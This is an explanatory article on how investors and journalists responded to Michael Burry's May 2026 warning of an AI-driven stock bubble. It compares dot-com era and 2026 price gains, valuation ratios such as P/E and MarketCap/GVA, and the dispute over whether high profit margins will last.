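# How market commentators answered Michael Burry's May 2026 warning of an AI stock bubble

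## Burry's warning of May 2026 and the people who answered it

Michael Burry is an American investor famous for betting against the US housing market before it collapsed in 2008. In May 2026 he warned readers of his newsletter that the stock market, which enthusiasm for artificial intelligence had driven to record highs, felt like the last months of the dot-com bubble. In that bubble, internet and technology shares surged in the late 1990s, peaked in March 2000, and then went through a long collapse. Over the next three weeks, journalists and newsletter editors wrote for and against Burry's warning, and other investors published their own views of the market. They disagreed about whether shares were too expensive and about which measurements could settle the question.

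Michael Lewis told the story of Burry's housing bet in *The Big Short*, and Christian Bale played Burry in the film. Burry ran a hedge fund, Scion Asset Management, until November 2025, when he closed it and returned his clients' money. InvestorPlace's *The End of the Bull Market Is Nigh*, one of the replies to his warning, quotes him telling them that his estimate of what securities were worth had for some time not been "in sync with the markets". He now writes a Substack newsletter, *Cassandra Unchained*, named after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed. Moneywise's *'The market has jumped the shark'* reports that it has more than 200,000 subscribers. His May posts continued a campaign against the AI boom. In March, *Foundations* (Burry, 2026) had pointed readers to his earlier essays against it, including "Supply Side Gluttony" and "Blessed Fraud".

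### Prices, profits and bets on a fall

A stock index is a number that tracks the combined price of a list of shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies and is usually what commentators mean by "the market". The Nasdaq 100 covers the 100 largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and most of its value is in technology. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, or SOX, covers 30 chip companies. Investors can't buy an index directly, so they buy exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Burry used QQQ, which tracks the Nasdaq 100, and SOXX, which holds chip companies.

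Investors most often judge whether a share is expensive by dividing its price by the company's yearly profit per share. If a share costs $100 and the company earned $4 per share over the past year, its price/earnings ratio (P/E) is 25, so a buyer pays $25 for each dollar of yearly profit. This is the trailing P/E, which uses profit the company has already made. The forward P/E uses the profit analysts forecast for the coming year. If they forecast $5 per share, the forward P/E is 20, and the share looks cheaper at the same price. In mid-May, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) gave Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, a trailing P/E of 43 and a forward P/E of 24, which implies a forecast of profit per share nearly 80% above the past year's.

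Profit depends in turn on the profit margin, the share of revenue that remains after costs. Suppose the company in the example has revenue of $20 per share, so that its $4 of profit is a margin of 20%. If competition cuts the margin to 10%, profit drops to $2 and the P/E of the same $100 share rises from 25 to 50. The price/revenue ratio, $100 divided by $20, is 5 in both cases. Much of the argument of May 2026 depends on this arithmetic. Tully (2026), in *Michael Burry, Paul Tudor Jones, and a Nobel-winner all see the same*, made the pessimists' argument that unusually high profits push P/Es down and make shares look cheaper than they are. That holds only if profits later fall back, and the optimists dispute that they will.

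Burry bet on a fall in two ways, short sales and put options. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. On May 4 Burry shorted Palantir, a data-analytics company, at $147 a share. The company reported results that evening. The next day, in *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026*, Burry (2026) gave the price as $135.91, which put him about $11 a share ahead before costs. If the price had doubled instead, he would have lost $147 a share. A short seller's potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high a share price can rise.

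A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share or fund at a set price (the strike) until a set date, and the owner can lose no more than the option's purchase price. On its last day, a SOXX put with a $330 strike pays $30 per share if the fund trades at $300, and expires worthless if the fund trades above $330. Before that day, the put's market price tends to rise when the fund falls, so an owner who sells in time can profit from a drop even if the fund stays well above the strike.

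### Burry's short position

Burry first disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir in November 2025 (Malik, 2026, *Michael Burry Makes Strong Bet On Big Tech, Semis Falling In 2027*). About two weeks before the post that drew most of the replies, he added a bet against chip companies as a group. Suresh (2026), in *Michael Burry Says SOX 'Will Return To Earth'*, reported on April 27 that he had a new position in SOXX puts, having bought "a decent number" with a $330 strike, expiring in January 2027. The SOX had risen about 148% in a year. Burry called the current phase of the rally "technical", a trader's term for price moves driven by patterns of buying and selling rather than by the companies' business.

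On May 4 Burry disclosed the size of his positions. According to Malik, puts on SOXX, QQQ, Nvidia, Palantir and the software company Oracle came to about 6.9% of his portfolio, which he described as slightly more than his usual limit. Outright short sales of Palantir and Tesla made up another 2.5%. He had also bought puts expiring in March 2027, with strikes of $525 on QQQ and $125 on Nvidia. He bet against Nvidia because he expected that over four years its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, would shrink by 15 percentage points and its growth would slow almost to zero.

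On May 6, Burry bought more SOXX puts at $330, along with January 2027 puts on QQQ at $550 and on Nvidia at $115 (Jain, 2026, *Michael Burry Adds To NVDA, QQQ Puts*). The same day, he published a chart that overlaid the SOX since 2022 on the SOX from 1996 to 2000, and wrote that the two were closer than they looked from the numbers alone.

A few days later he described all this as a "significant leveraged short position". That description is compatible with a figure of 9.4% of his portfolio, because a put with a strike price far below the market price costs little compared with the shares it covers. "Leveraged" here means that a small outlay can carry a large bet. The percentages also date from before the purchases of May 6, so they give only a rough idea of what he held when the warning appeared.

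The Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has a blunt message on the stock market for 2026* (2026), a story from the financial site TheStreet, described the SOXX puts as a bet on a decline of roughly 30%. The puts had a strike of $330, which is consistent with a fund price of about $470. Chip shares were still climbing fast in early May, which increased the fall needed to reach the strike.

### The posts of May 8 and May 10

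On Friday, May 8, Burry listened to the radio on a long drive and heard what he called "absolutely non-stop AI". The economic news that day was mixed. TIKR's *Michael Burry Warns of Dot-Com Bubble Repeat* (2026) reported that US employers had added 115,000 jobs in April, against a forecast of 55,000. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment fell to a record low. Oil was expensive because of the war with Iran, and Financial News' *‘The Big Short’ Burry says the market feels like the final stage* (2026) suggested that investors were disregarding the bad news because they hoped peace would lower the price. The S&P 500 closed at 7,398, a record according to Index.vn (2026). The SOX rose more than 10% that week, bringing its gain for the year to about 65%.

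Burry wrote that day that jobs and consumer sentiment had nothing to do with the rise in stocks, which "are going straight up because they have been going straight up". He attributed the rise to "a two letter thesis that everyone thinks they understand" and said it was "feeling like the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble". He was claiming that people were buying because prices were rising, as well as comparing the market to an earlier bubble. The day's data support that claim less clearly than he implied, because job growth had been twice the forecast and an investor could have bought shares on that news alone.

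The longer warning, *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026* (Burry, 2026), followed that weekend. Substack dates it May 11 despite the title, so some press accounts place it on Sunday and others on Monday. It opens with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Burry admits that he has become "a meme" for predicting crashes, lists the calls he believes he got right, and blames most of the others on reporters who misread regulatory filings. The free text ends with the words "Today however, I am telling". The rest is for paying subscribers, and its wording is public only through quotations in the press.

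Moneywise quoted the central passage of Burry's warning: "The NASDAQ 100, complete reversal", and then, "I am calling something. The market has jumped the shark." The last phrase comes from television, where it describes the moment a series starts to decline. *Michael Burry Warns Of A Complete Reversal Of Nasdaq 100* (Jain, 2026) reported that he also compared the scene to a "bloody car crash, minutes before it happens". He supported the comparison with the price gains of the leading Nasdaq shares, and he accused some companies of overstating their earnings.

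Burry advised most readers to reduce their exposure to stocks, especially technology stocks, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a press report. He said to "reduce positions almost entirely" in any stock "going parabolic", meaning one whose price is rising ever more steeply. He did not tell readers to copy his own bets. Briefs' *Michael Burry Is Shorting AI Stocks But Tells Investors To Stay Out* (2026) noted that he thought shorting was too costly for most people.

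Burry's timing was less definite than the car-crash line suggests. City AM's *Big Short guru* reports that, in the same post, he allowed that the rally might last another week, a month, three months or a year, and insisted only that "the resolution will be to much lower prices". A market that kept rising into the spring of 2027 would not contradict that forecast, but it would ruin his options, because the SOXX puts expire in January 2027 and the last of the disclosed Nvidia and QQQ puts expire in March.

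### The respondents

Some of the people who disagreed or agreed with Burry were not answering him. *(More) Roses Amid Garbage and Trap Doors* (Hussman, 2026), the monthly letter of John Hussman, a fund manager who once taught finance at the University of Michigan, does not mention Burry. It appeared on the site Advisor Perspectives on May 8, two days before the "jumped the shark" post. Paul Tudor Jones, a hedge fund manager known for predicting the crash of 1987, spoke to CNBC that same week. He too was reminded of 1999, but he took the comparison to mean that the rally might have a year or two left.

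Three articles do respond to Burry by name. Shawn Tully, a senior editor at *Fortune*, largely sided with him on May 13. InvestorPlace's Jeff Remsburg disagreed around May 20, in a piece whose title plays on Burry's line that the end "is nigh". Benzinga's *Michael Burry Keeps Calling The Top* (2026), published on May 29, presented a market indicator from Giuseppe Sette, co-founder and president of the analytics firm Reflexivity. Even in these articles, the journalists partly created the exchange. Remsburg relied on two colleagues, the newsletter editors Louis Navellier and Luke Lango, and neither mentions Burry in the passages he quotes. The views that Benzinga attributes to Sette don't mention Burry either.

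| Who | Role | Date (2026) | Claim | Kind of evidence | Names Burry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussman | Fund manager | By May 8 | US shares stand at the most extreme valuations in the country's history | Market value compared with company revenue | No |
| Paul Tudor Jones | Hedge fund manager | Week of May 8 | The market resembles 1999 and could rise for one or two more years | Historical comparison | Not in the reported remarks |
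| Tully | Magazine editor | May 13 | Peak profits hide how expensive shares are | Price compared with ten years of average earnings | Yes, in support |
| InvestorPlace (Remsburg, Navellier, Lango) | Newsletter editors | About May 20 | Earnings are keeping up with prices, and nothing in sight would start a crash | Company earnings, bond yields, AI spending plans | Yes, though not in the quoted remarks of Navellier and Lango |
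| Benzinga, reporting Sette | News outlet; analytics executive | May 29 | The rally is sound while the largest companies keep a higher P/E than the next largest | Gap between two average P/Es | Yes, though not in Sette's reported remarks |

Sette takes investors' willingness to pay more for the biggest companies as a sign of confidence, and jokingly calls his indicator "Screw Value Investing". It is easy to misread as a claim that shares are cheap, but it is closer to the opposite.

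Most of these people had something to sell, and so did Burry, who charges for his newsletter and would profit from the fall he predicted. In his next letter, *Record Extremes, Alternative Investments, and the Hippo* (2026), Hussman warned investors who hold neither "safety nets" nor "alternative assets", and his firm sells products of that kind, including funds that hedge against market losses. He has long been alarmed about valuations and publishes the measures behind his view, so readers can check his case without taking his word for it.

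InvestorPlace has the opposite incentive because it sells stock-picking newsletters, which appeal more to people who want to own stocks. Remsburg's article ends with links to presentations by Navellier and Lango. His main example of a company growing into its price is Powell Industries, which makes electrical equipment for data centers, and he discloses that he owns the shares. Sette's interest is less direct. Reflexivity sells market analysis, and an article built around its chart is good publicity whether the market rises or falls.

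## Price rises compared with the dot-com years

Burry first supported his comparison to 1999-2000 with share prices alone. On Wednesday, May 6, he posted a comparison on X using data from the brokerage BTIG and Bloomberg, according to JBizNews' *Michael Burry Compares Today’s ‘More Extreme’ Nasdaq Surge To Dot-Com Bubble* (2026). The ten best-performing stocks in the Nasdaq 100 had gained an average of 784% in the twelve months to May 5. The ten best of 1999 had gained 559%, and the ten best of the year before the March 2000 peak had gained 622%, according to IBTimes UK's *Today's Tech Stock Rally More 'Extreme' Than the Dot-com Bubble* (2026).

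Jonathan Krinsky, BTIG's chief market technician, had published the 784% figure in a note the same day. Krinsky, who as a technician studies price charts rather than company accounts, drew a milder conclusion from it than Burry did. Dow Jones' *Top-Performing Nasdaq Stocks Are Partying Like They Did near the Peak* (2026) quotes him saying that the SOX might fall by 25% to 30%. He did not expect a fall close to the 84% it lost between 2000 and 2002, because the companies' business was "clearly better today". He also admitted that he had been too cautious about chip shares until then.

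### Ten winners chosen afterwards

An analyst averages the one-year gains of the ten Nasdaq 100 stocks that rose most, giving each equal weight, then does the same for an earlier year. The average leaves out the other 90 stocks, and nobody knew at the start of the year which ten would rise most, so it doesn't show what an ordinary investor earned. The index consists of the largest companies, so the same price rise can bring a smaller company into the index and put it in the top ten. Because these flaws affect both periods, comparing the two averages is fairer than using either one alone.

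A single stock can still raise the average substantially. Suppose one stock rises 3,000% and nine others rise 538% each. Their average gain is about 784%. Ten stocks that each rose 784% would have the same average, but the typical winner would have gained far more.

A single stock raised the average more in the real figures of May 2026 than in the invented ones. SanDisk, which makes memory chips, had risen 3,960%, and the other nine stocks averaged about 431%. The 1999 average was also raised by one stock, the mobile phone chip maker Qualcomm, whose gain Burry put at 2,620%. If that was its gain for the calendar year, the other nine winners of 1999 averaged about 330%, so 2026 is still ahead when the top stock is left out of both years. The lead over the year before the peak is less secure, because if SanDisk had only matched Qualcomm's 2,620%, the 2026 average would have been 650%, barely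 above the 2000 figure of 622%.

The median gain of the ten stocks is a clearer comparison because one enormous winner can't distort it. GMT8 Press' *Comparison between 2000 and 2026* (2026), also drawing on BTIG, gave a median gain of 354% in 2026 and 455% before the 2000 peak. By that measure, the typical winner had risen less in 2026 than in 2000, which reverses Burry's ranking. The 2026 winners had more in common, however. Nine of the ten made chips, chipmaking equipment or data storage, and the tenth was the media company Warner Bros. Discovery. Most of the earlier ten were software companies.

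In *THE BIG SHORT IS THE WRONG SCRIPT*, a direct reply to Burry, the Substack writer wsissener (2026) raised a different objection, that a price rise can't show whether a share has become more expensive relative to profit. SanDisk's price went from about $50 to $1,562 in roughly fourteen months, while its forward P/E fell from 45 to under 10. For both to be true, analysts must have raised their forecast of yearly profit from about $1 per share to more than $156. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a mania from the price alone. But whether the share is overpriced then depends on the forecast, and memory-chip makers have long made large profits in shortages and losses in the gluts that follow. The writer, whose newsletter sells stock picks, expects the shortage to last.

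### The rally in chip shares

The SOX is better evidence than the ten winners because its members were fixed before the rally. By May 8 it was up 65% for the year, compared with 50% a week earlier, so that week's 10% rise supplied nearly a quarter of the year's gain. *The Scene of the Bloody Car Crash, Minutes Before It Happens* (Phillips, 2026) reports Burry's argument that chip and technology stocks rose similarly fast in the months before March 2000.

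His chart overlaying the two rallies is weaker evidence than it seems. Whoever draws such a chart chooses which dates to line up and how to scale the two lines, and most steep rises can be made to look alike with the right choices. The chart also shows the dot-com collapse, as if the current rally were bound to end the same way.

A 30% drop in the SOX from its May 8 level, the worst case Krinsky gave, would still have left people who had held the chip index since January with a gain of about 15%. Erasing the year's gain would have taken a drop of nearly 40%.

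### Tudor Jones expected the rise to continue

Paul Tudor Jones saw the same likeness but had recently added to his AI stocks. In a CNBC interview on May 7, the day before Burry's post about the last months of the bubble, he placed the market about a year before the peak, as investingLive (2026) reported. He based his view on the personal computer and the commercial internet, each of which he credited with a productivity boom of four to five and a half years. "We've got another year or two to run," he said, estimating that the AI boom was "50 or 60%" complete (Jain (2026), in *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code*).

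The estimate depends on when the boom began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three and a half years before the interview. If the boom began then, one of the length he described had between six months and two years left, which fits his "year or two". But if it was only 50% or 60% complete by the interview, it had more than two years left. Two precedents are also a very small sample for estimating an average length.

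IBTimes UK's *Paul Tudor Jones Warns of a 'Breathtaking' Market Crash* (2026) presents "50 or 60%" as the room left for gains, which reverses Tudor Jones's meaning. The same article gives his estimate of the remaining rise as around 40%. Tully also quoted him warning that a further run could end in "breathtaking kinds of corrections". Acting on both forecasts is risky, because if the market rises 40% and then halves, an investor who holds throughout ends up 30% below the starting point. Tudor Jones can profit only if he sells in time, and the comparison with 1999 doesn't show when that is. He had already made that comparison in October 2025, when he called the market "so much more potentially explosive" (Fortune (2025)). Seven months later, he still placed it about a year before the top.

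### The debate over 1997 or 1999

Other strategists compared the market to an earlier year. On May 18, *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described two camps. Julian Emanuel of the investment bank Evercore ISI thought the rally since March "feels like 1999", because relatives, doctors and Uber drivers were all talking about AI stocks. The fund manager Dan Niles compared it to 1997, when companies were in the third or fourth year of building the internet and had further to go.

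Jeff Buchbinder of the brokerage LPL Financial gave figures that supported the commentators who likened the market to 1997. The Nasdaq 100 had risen about 140% since the launch of ChatGPT, compared with 1,090% between the debut of Netscape, the company behind the first popular web browser, and the peak of March 2000. The earlier rise took about five years, whether "debut" means the browser's release in December 1994 or the company's first share sale in August 1995. It was longer than the rise since ChatGPT but also faster, at 60% to 70% a year compared with about 29%. Buchbinder's comparison favors the optimists in one respect, because the current rise is unfinished while the dot-com figure covers a complete rise, including its wildest months.

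Burry and Buchbinder reached opposite conclusions about the Nasdaq 100 because Burry used its ten best-performing stocks over one year and Buchbinder used the whole index over the whole boom. Even when both sides use the whole index, the starting date can change which boom looks larger. For example, suppose two indexes each start a boom at 100. A year before the end, the first is at 160 and the second is at 850, and they finish at 240 and 1,190. The first rose faster over the last year, by 50% against 40%, but the second rose more over the whole boom, by 1,090% against 140%.

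In early June Burry compared gains over an even shorter period. The Nasdaq 100 had risen 33.4% in two months, compared with 37.3% in the run-up to its peak on March 10, 2000 (Suresh, 2026, *Dot-Com Bubble Deja Vu?*).

| What the comparison measures | 2026 | Dot-com years | Larger rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain of the ten best Nasdaq 100 stocks in a year | 784% | 622% | 2026 |
| Median gain of the same ten | 354% | 455% | Dot-com years |
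| Nasdaq 100 over two months | 33.4% | 37.3% | Dot-com years, narrowly |
| Nasdaq 100 since the launch of ChatGPT or the debut of Netscape | About 140% | 1,090% | Dot-com years, by far |

The two booms look similar over short periods but very different over the long one. This is partly an artifact of measurement, but it also reflects a real change in the 2026 market. After three years of fairly ordinary gains, prices had begun to rise almost as fast as in early 2000. An investor worried about the next few months has reason to look at this recent pace. The total rise matters more for how far prices could fall, since a market that has risen twelvefold has more gains to lose than one that has slightly more than doubled.

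### Leaders that rise alone

Jim Paulsen, a veteran strategist who once worked for the research firm Leuthold Group and now writes a newsletter, looked at whether the rest of the market was rising too. He divides the S&P 500 into "new era" stocks (technology and communications companies) and "old era" stocks, such as banks and manufacturers. The new-era group makes up about 46% of the index (Paulsen (2026), in *Observations*). He then measures the correlation between the two groups' daily price movements over the past year. A correlation near 1 means the groups rise and fall together, and one near zero means their movements are unrelated.

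He read about 30 years of data as showing that rallies led by new-era stocks have generally lasted while the two groups stayed reasonably correlated. In May he saw AI shares "racing ahead almost in isolation", as Moneywise quoted him, and took that as a warning. Other measures also showed a narrow rally. Phillips reported that fewer than 55% of S&P 500 stocks were above their 50-day moving average, although the index had just risen 7%. Goldman Sachs found the median S&P 500 stock 13% below its high of the past year while the index was setting records. Yet Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei judged the market "far less narrow" than in 1999-2000.

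Paulsen's rule rests on a handful of cases, because new-era stocks have had only a few booms in thirty years. His forecast was much milder than Burry's. *Jim Paulsen Sounds Alarm On US Stocks, Sees Correction Signs ‘Ripening’* (Paul, 2026) reports that by June 22 he thought the signs of a correction were "ripening" but considered a full bear market unlikely in 2026. He expected old-era companies to limit the damage because their shares had stayed reasonably priced. He therefore sees the gap between the groups as a danger to the leaders and some protection for the rest of the market.

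### Hussman's warning flags

Over 40 years, John Hussman has created scores of what he calls overextension flags, each marking a condition he associates with a market extreme. He considers any single flag a "weak sensor" and pays attention when many appear together. In his June letter, Hussman reported that more than 55 warning flags had appeared on only four days since 1992, including a recent session and March 24, 2000, at the peak of the technology bubble. He also reported that 36 flags from a separate weekly set had appeared in each of the two weeks before the letter, compared with a record 40 in the week of the 2000 peak.

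Hussman's count combines far more information than Burry's ten stocks, but he presumably designed many of the flags after 2000, knowing what the market had looked like at the top. Such flags will appear in large numbers at that peak, so only the later occasions can be used to test them. Three earlier days with more than 55 flags are also too few to estimate the odds of a fall.

He does not give odds. In November 2021 he wrote of a similar cluster, "Emphatically, this is not a forecast," and he repeated the sentence in June. He wrote that market behavior was "consistent with" a speculative top even leaving aside valuation, which he measures with MarketCap/GVA. He added that the market might still advance and that his investment method did not depend on a peak. The 2021 cluster did come within two months of the start of the 2022 decline.

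### Lamont's measure of the spread between stocks

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, argued against the bubble view in January in *We are Not in an AI Bubble* (Acadian Asset Management, 2026). By June, the spread of returns between stocks had made him uneasy.

He measures that spread, which he calls dispersion, as the standard deviation of stocks' returns in a single month, weighted by the companies' market value. Suppose half the market gains 10% in a month and the other half stays flat. The market gains 5%, each half is 5 points from that average, and dispersion is 5%. If one half gains 20% and the other loses 10%, the market again gains 5%, but dispersion is 15%. Lamont (2026) explained in *The frenzied serenity of the stock market* that an index can therefore look calm while its stocks swing sharply.

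May 2026 resembled the second case. World stocks returned 5.2% with a dispersion of 15.6%, about twice the average of 7.6% since 1995. In Acadian Asset Management's *The whirlwind is upon us* (2026), Lamont ranked May's dispersion third among 377 months, behind December 1999 at 18.2% and February 2000 at 15.9%. April 2026 came fourth, at 15.0%. Two memory-chip makers, Micron and SK Hynix, made up 1.1% of the world market's value at the start of May and produced 17% of its return that month. Micron rose 87.8%.

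Lamont also described how such a rise could lead to further rises. Professional managers are usually judged against an index, and one who owned neither Micron nor SK Hynix fell 0.9 percentage points behind in May. Some will buy the shares to avoid falling further behind, which raises the price again. This is a plausible mechanism for what Burry claimed, that people were buying because prices were rising, but Lamont raised it as a concern and did not show that it was happening.

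April 2009, when stocks were beginning to recover from the financial crisis, ranked fifth on Lamont's list, so high dispersion can accompany the start of a long rise as well as the end of one. Lamont proposed watching what happened to the winners next. If they lost their gains, as the winners of December 1999 did, that would suggest speculation. If they kept rising, as the winners did after news of a COVID vaccine arrived in November 2020, that would suggest the gains reflected real news about profits. Early evidence, covering only one month, pointed to speculation. In July, the 47 large US stocks that had at least doubled in the first half of 2026 fell 21.6% on average (Webull (2026)).

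Dispersion plays only a small part in Lamont's view of bubbles. His main test has four conditions, which he calls the four horsemen: overvaluation, a widespread belief in a bubble, heavy issuance of new shares, and large inflows of money from investors. Issuance matters because insiders know their company best and have reason to sell shares when the price is too high. In February he considered every condition met except issuance, since companies were buying back about $1 trillion of their own stock (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*).

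By June that condition was close to being met. Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast of the year's IPO proceeds to a record $225 billion, SpaceX was going public, and OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to follow. Lamont still declined to call the market a bubble, leaving open whether the price moves were speculation, a sensible response to AI's prospects, or a mixture of the two.

### How early the same signals came before

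Extreme gains, isolated leaders and wide dispersion are good evidence that many people are speculating, because ordinary news about profits seldom moves so many large companies so far in a month. These patterns can't be used to predict when the speculation will end, because the time between them and past peaks has varied.

Krinsky had seen a similarity to 1999 as early as July 2025, when the Nasdaq 100 closed above its average price of the past 20 days for the 60th session in a row (Dow Jones' *Party Like It’s 1999* (2025)). The comparable run in 1999 ended more than a year before the market peaked in March 2000. Dispersion was highest three months before that peak and stayed high while the market fell through 2001, so a reader could not have told from its level on Lamont's chart whether the market had already peaked.

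Goldman's strategists studied sharp rallies in momentum stocks, meaning those that have recently risen most, when the market was near a high. Lichtenberg listed mid-1998, late 1999 and late 2021 among the precedents, which were followed by weak S&P 500 returns. The late 2021 rally came only weeks before the market's peak, the late 1999 rally a few months before, and the mid-1998 rally about twenty months before. A delay of twenty months after May 2026 would put the peak in early 2028, about a year after Burry's SOXX puts expire.

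## Long-run valuation and Hussman's forecast of a collapse

Hussman's main argument is about valuation, unlike his warning flags, which measure price movement and leave out what companies earn or sell. He compares the market value of US companies with their revenue and finds shares more expensive than ever before in US history. In his June letter, he wrote that historical norms suggest an eventual loss "on the order of 70%", and that he would be "wholly unsurprised" by a fall of that size in both technology shares and the broad market in the coming years.

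In the same letter, Hussman insisted that he was not making a market call, and, as with his warning flags, he gave no date or odds. He does expect a fall, though, and has forecast its rough size. Eight months before Burry's warning, he wrote in *Singularity and the Buzzard*, "for the record, yes, I expect this bubble to collapse" (Hussman, 2025).

### Why Hussman uses revenue

A share is a claim on all the cash a company will ever pay its owners, and most of that cash usually comes more than ten years in the future. A valuation ratio is a shortcut for adding up those payments, and it works only if the profit or revenue it uses is typical of the long run. Hussman trusts revenue more than profit here, because profit margins may stay high for five or ten years and then fall back.

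Hussman uses gross value added instead of total revenue because companies sell to each other, so adding up their revenues counts some goods more than once. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $5. Their revenues total $8, although shoppers spent only $5. Gross value added counts only the value each business adds to what it buys, which is $1, $1 and $3, or $5 in all.

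MarketCap/GVA divides the market value of US nonfinancial companies by their gross value added, including an estimate of their revenue abroad. It is in effect a price/revenue ratio for the whole economy. In Hussman's figures, which begin in 1928, the ratio had already passed its 1929 and 2000 peaks by September 2025, and he reported a new record in his early May letter.

He prefers this ratio because, of the measures he has studied, it has had the closest correlation with later returns. To show this, he plots the ratio at each date since 1928 against the return of the S&P 500, including dividends, over the following 12 years. He uses a logarithmic scale, on which a fall in the ratio from 4 to 2 covers the same distance as a fall from 2 to 1, because both cost an investor the same percentage.

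### How a high ratio lowers later returns

Hussman explains the link between price and return with an IOU that pays $1 a year forever. A buyer who pays $10 for it earns 10% a year, one who pays $20 earns 5%, and one who pays $100 earns 1%. Because the payments never change, a higher price means a lower return.

Shares differ because the payments can grow and the owner can sell. The price of a share then depends on the growth of revenue and on the change in the price/revenue ratio. Suppose revenue grows 5% a year for 12 years while the ratio halves:

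- Revenue ends at 1.05^12, or about 1.80 times its starting level.
- Half the ratio on 1.80 times the revenue gives a price of about 0.90 times the starting price.
- Over 12 years, that is a loss of about 0.9% a year before dividends.

If the ratio had stayed the same, the price would have risen 5% a year. The halving lowered the investor's annual return by nearly six percentage points.

This arithmetic gives the final price but not the path to it. The ratio could halve in the first year, causing a crash of 47.5%, and the price could then rise 5% a year for 11 years. Or the ratio could fall a little every year, so that the price declines by 0.9% a year without a crash. An investor who held throughout would end up with the same result either way. So someone who accepts all of Hussman's reasoning about valuation has grounds to expect poor returns for a decade or so, but needs a further reason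 to expect a collapse.

How much shareholders would lose depends on how quickly the price-to-revenue ratio returns to its norm. If revenue doesn't change, a 70% fall in price back to the norm implies a starting ratio of about 3.3 times the norm. If the ratio fell by the same 70% over 12 years while revenue grew 5% a year, the price would end about 46% lower, a loss of 5% a year. That would be a miserable result for shareholders, but quite different from losing 70% in two or three years.

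Jeremy Grantham, a British investor known for warning about earlier bubbles, gave nearly the same figure in June. According to Wallstreetcn's *传奇投资者：现在美股是史上最贵，最终跌幅会接近70%*, he put the fall from the peak to the long-term trend at close to 70% and said nobody could tell when it would come. Grantham and Hussman both assume that prices will return to a historical norm, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

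Hussman also estimated in August 2025 that if valuations never fell from their level at the time, investors who held shares permanently would earn about 5.7% a year. The figure would be lower at the higher valuations of May 2026, other things being equal. Even so, it would hardly be a disastrous return, given that Tully put the yield on ten-year US government bonds in the mid-4% range that month.

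Hussman's forecast of a collapse depends on a claim about investors' expectations. He defines a bubble as a gap between the return investors expect, which they infer from past price rises, and the return that the companies' future cash can deliver at current prices. He thinks prices will collapse when investors notice the gap. People who expect 10% and learn that they will get 5% have a reason to sell, so he may be right. But investors who already expect modest returns, and are content with one percentage point more than government bonds pay, would not have that reason.

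### Technology shares at normal margins

Hussman makes the same argument about the technology companies in the S&P 500, where it has the largest effect. In June they had a P/E of 45 and a record operating profit margin of 30%, which he says is well over three times the norm in earlier market cycles.

A company with revenue of $100 and a profit of $30 would be worth $1,350 at a P/E of 45. If its margin fell from 30% to 10%, its profit would be $10, and the same price would be 135 times profit. The price would have to fall by two-thirds for the P/E to return to 45.

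The answer depends heavily on how far margins fall. At a margin of 20%, still about double the old norm, the P/E would be 67.5. Revenue growth could also offset the fall in margins. If revenue tripled while the margin fell to a third of its current level, profit would be unchanged, and revenue growing 15% a year would triple in about eight years. Shareholders would have gone eight years without an increase in profit, a poor outcome for a share priced at 45 times earnings, but the P/E would never have reached 135.

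Hussman's June letter also reprints figures he published near the peak of the dot-com bubble. Dividing each price/revenue ratio by the matching P/E gives the implied profit margin.

| Technology stocks in the S&P 500 | P/E | Price/revenue | Implied profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975-1995 average | 17 | 1.1 | About 6% |
| March 2000 | 70 | 6.8 | About 10% |
| June 2026 | 45 | 11.6 | About 26% |

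The implied margin for 2026 is a little below the 30% that Hussman quotes, perhaps because the figures use different definitions of profit, but the gap doesn't affect the comparison. Technology shares were about a third cheaper in June 2026 than in March 2000 by P/E, but about 70% more expensive by price/revenue. Commentators can therefore be quoting correct figures whether they call the shares cheaper or more expensive than in 2000. The rise in margins accounts for almost all of the difference between the two measures.

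John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, put more weight than Hussman on earnings-based valuations. Rogelberg (2026), in *One AI bubble has already burst*, reported in March that Higgins thought the bubble in AI shares was over by that measure. But Higgins was more worried about what might come next because, like Hussman, he doubted that the AI companies' soaring earnings would last.

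### The dispute over profit margins

The Felder Report, a weekly market newsletter, quoted Hussman in May as marveling at investors' confidence that high margins "will be permanent". Much of the rise in margins may be lasting. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a successful program can earn a high margin for as long as customers stay with it. A few companies dominate search, cloud computing and AI chips. The US government also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2018, which let companies keep more of their profits.

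The mix of companies has changed as well, and this can raise a price/revenue ratio even if no company becomes more expensive. In a hypothetical market, grocers keep 3% of their revenue as profit and software companies keep 30%. All of them have a P/E of 20, so the grocers trade at 0.6 times revenue and the software companies at 6 times. If software grows from a tenth of the market's revenue to half, the market's price/revenue ratio rises from about 1.1 to 3.3, even though every company still has a P/E of 20.

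This is a serious problem for any comparison of MarketCap/GVA in 2026 with its level in 1929 or 1970. It affects Hussman's technology figures less, because he compares technology companies with other technology companies. But that sector has also shifted from assembling computers toward software and chip design, which have higher margins.

Hussman concedes in his May letter that rising margins "partly" explain the extreme readings of his revenue-based measures. He replies that high corporate margins are "the mirror image" of record deficits among households and government. He calls this an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition, because one person's spending is another's income.

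A small economy without foreign trade or investment shows how a government deficit can add to company profits. Companies pay $80 in wages. The government pays households another $20 and taxes them $10, so it runs a deficit of $10. Households spend the remaining $90, which leaves companies a profit of $10 after wages, equal to the deficit. If the government balances its budget by cutting its payments to $10, households have only $80 to spend and the profit disappears.

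Hussman concludes that anyone who assumes permanently high margins also assumes permanently large deficits. The logic is sound, but permanent deficits are less far-fetched than he suggests, since the US government has run one every year since 2002. The identity also can't be used to predict when a deficit will shrink or which companies would lose profit if it did, and a cut in government spending could ruin a retailer's margin without ruining Nvidia's.

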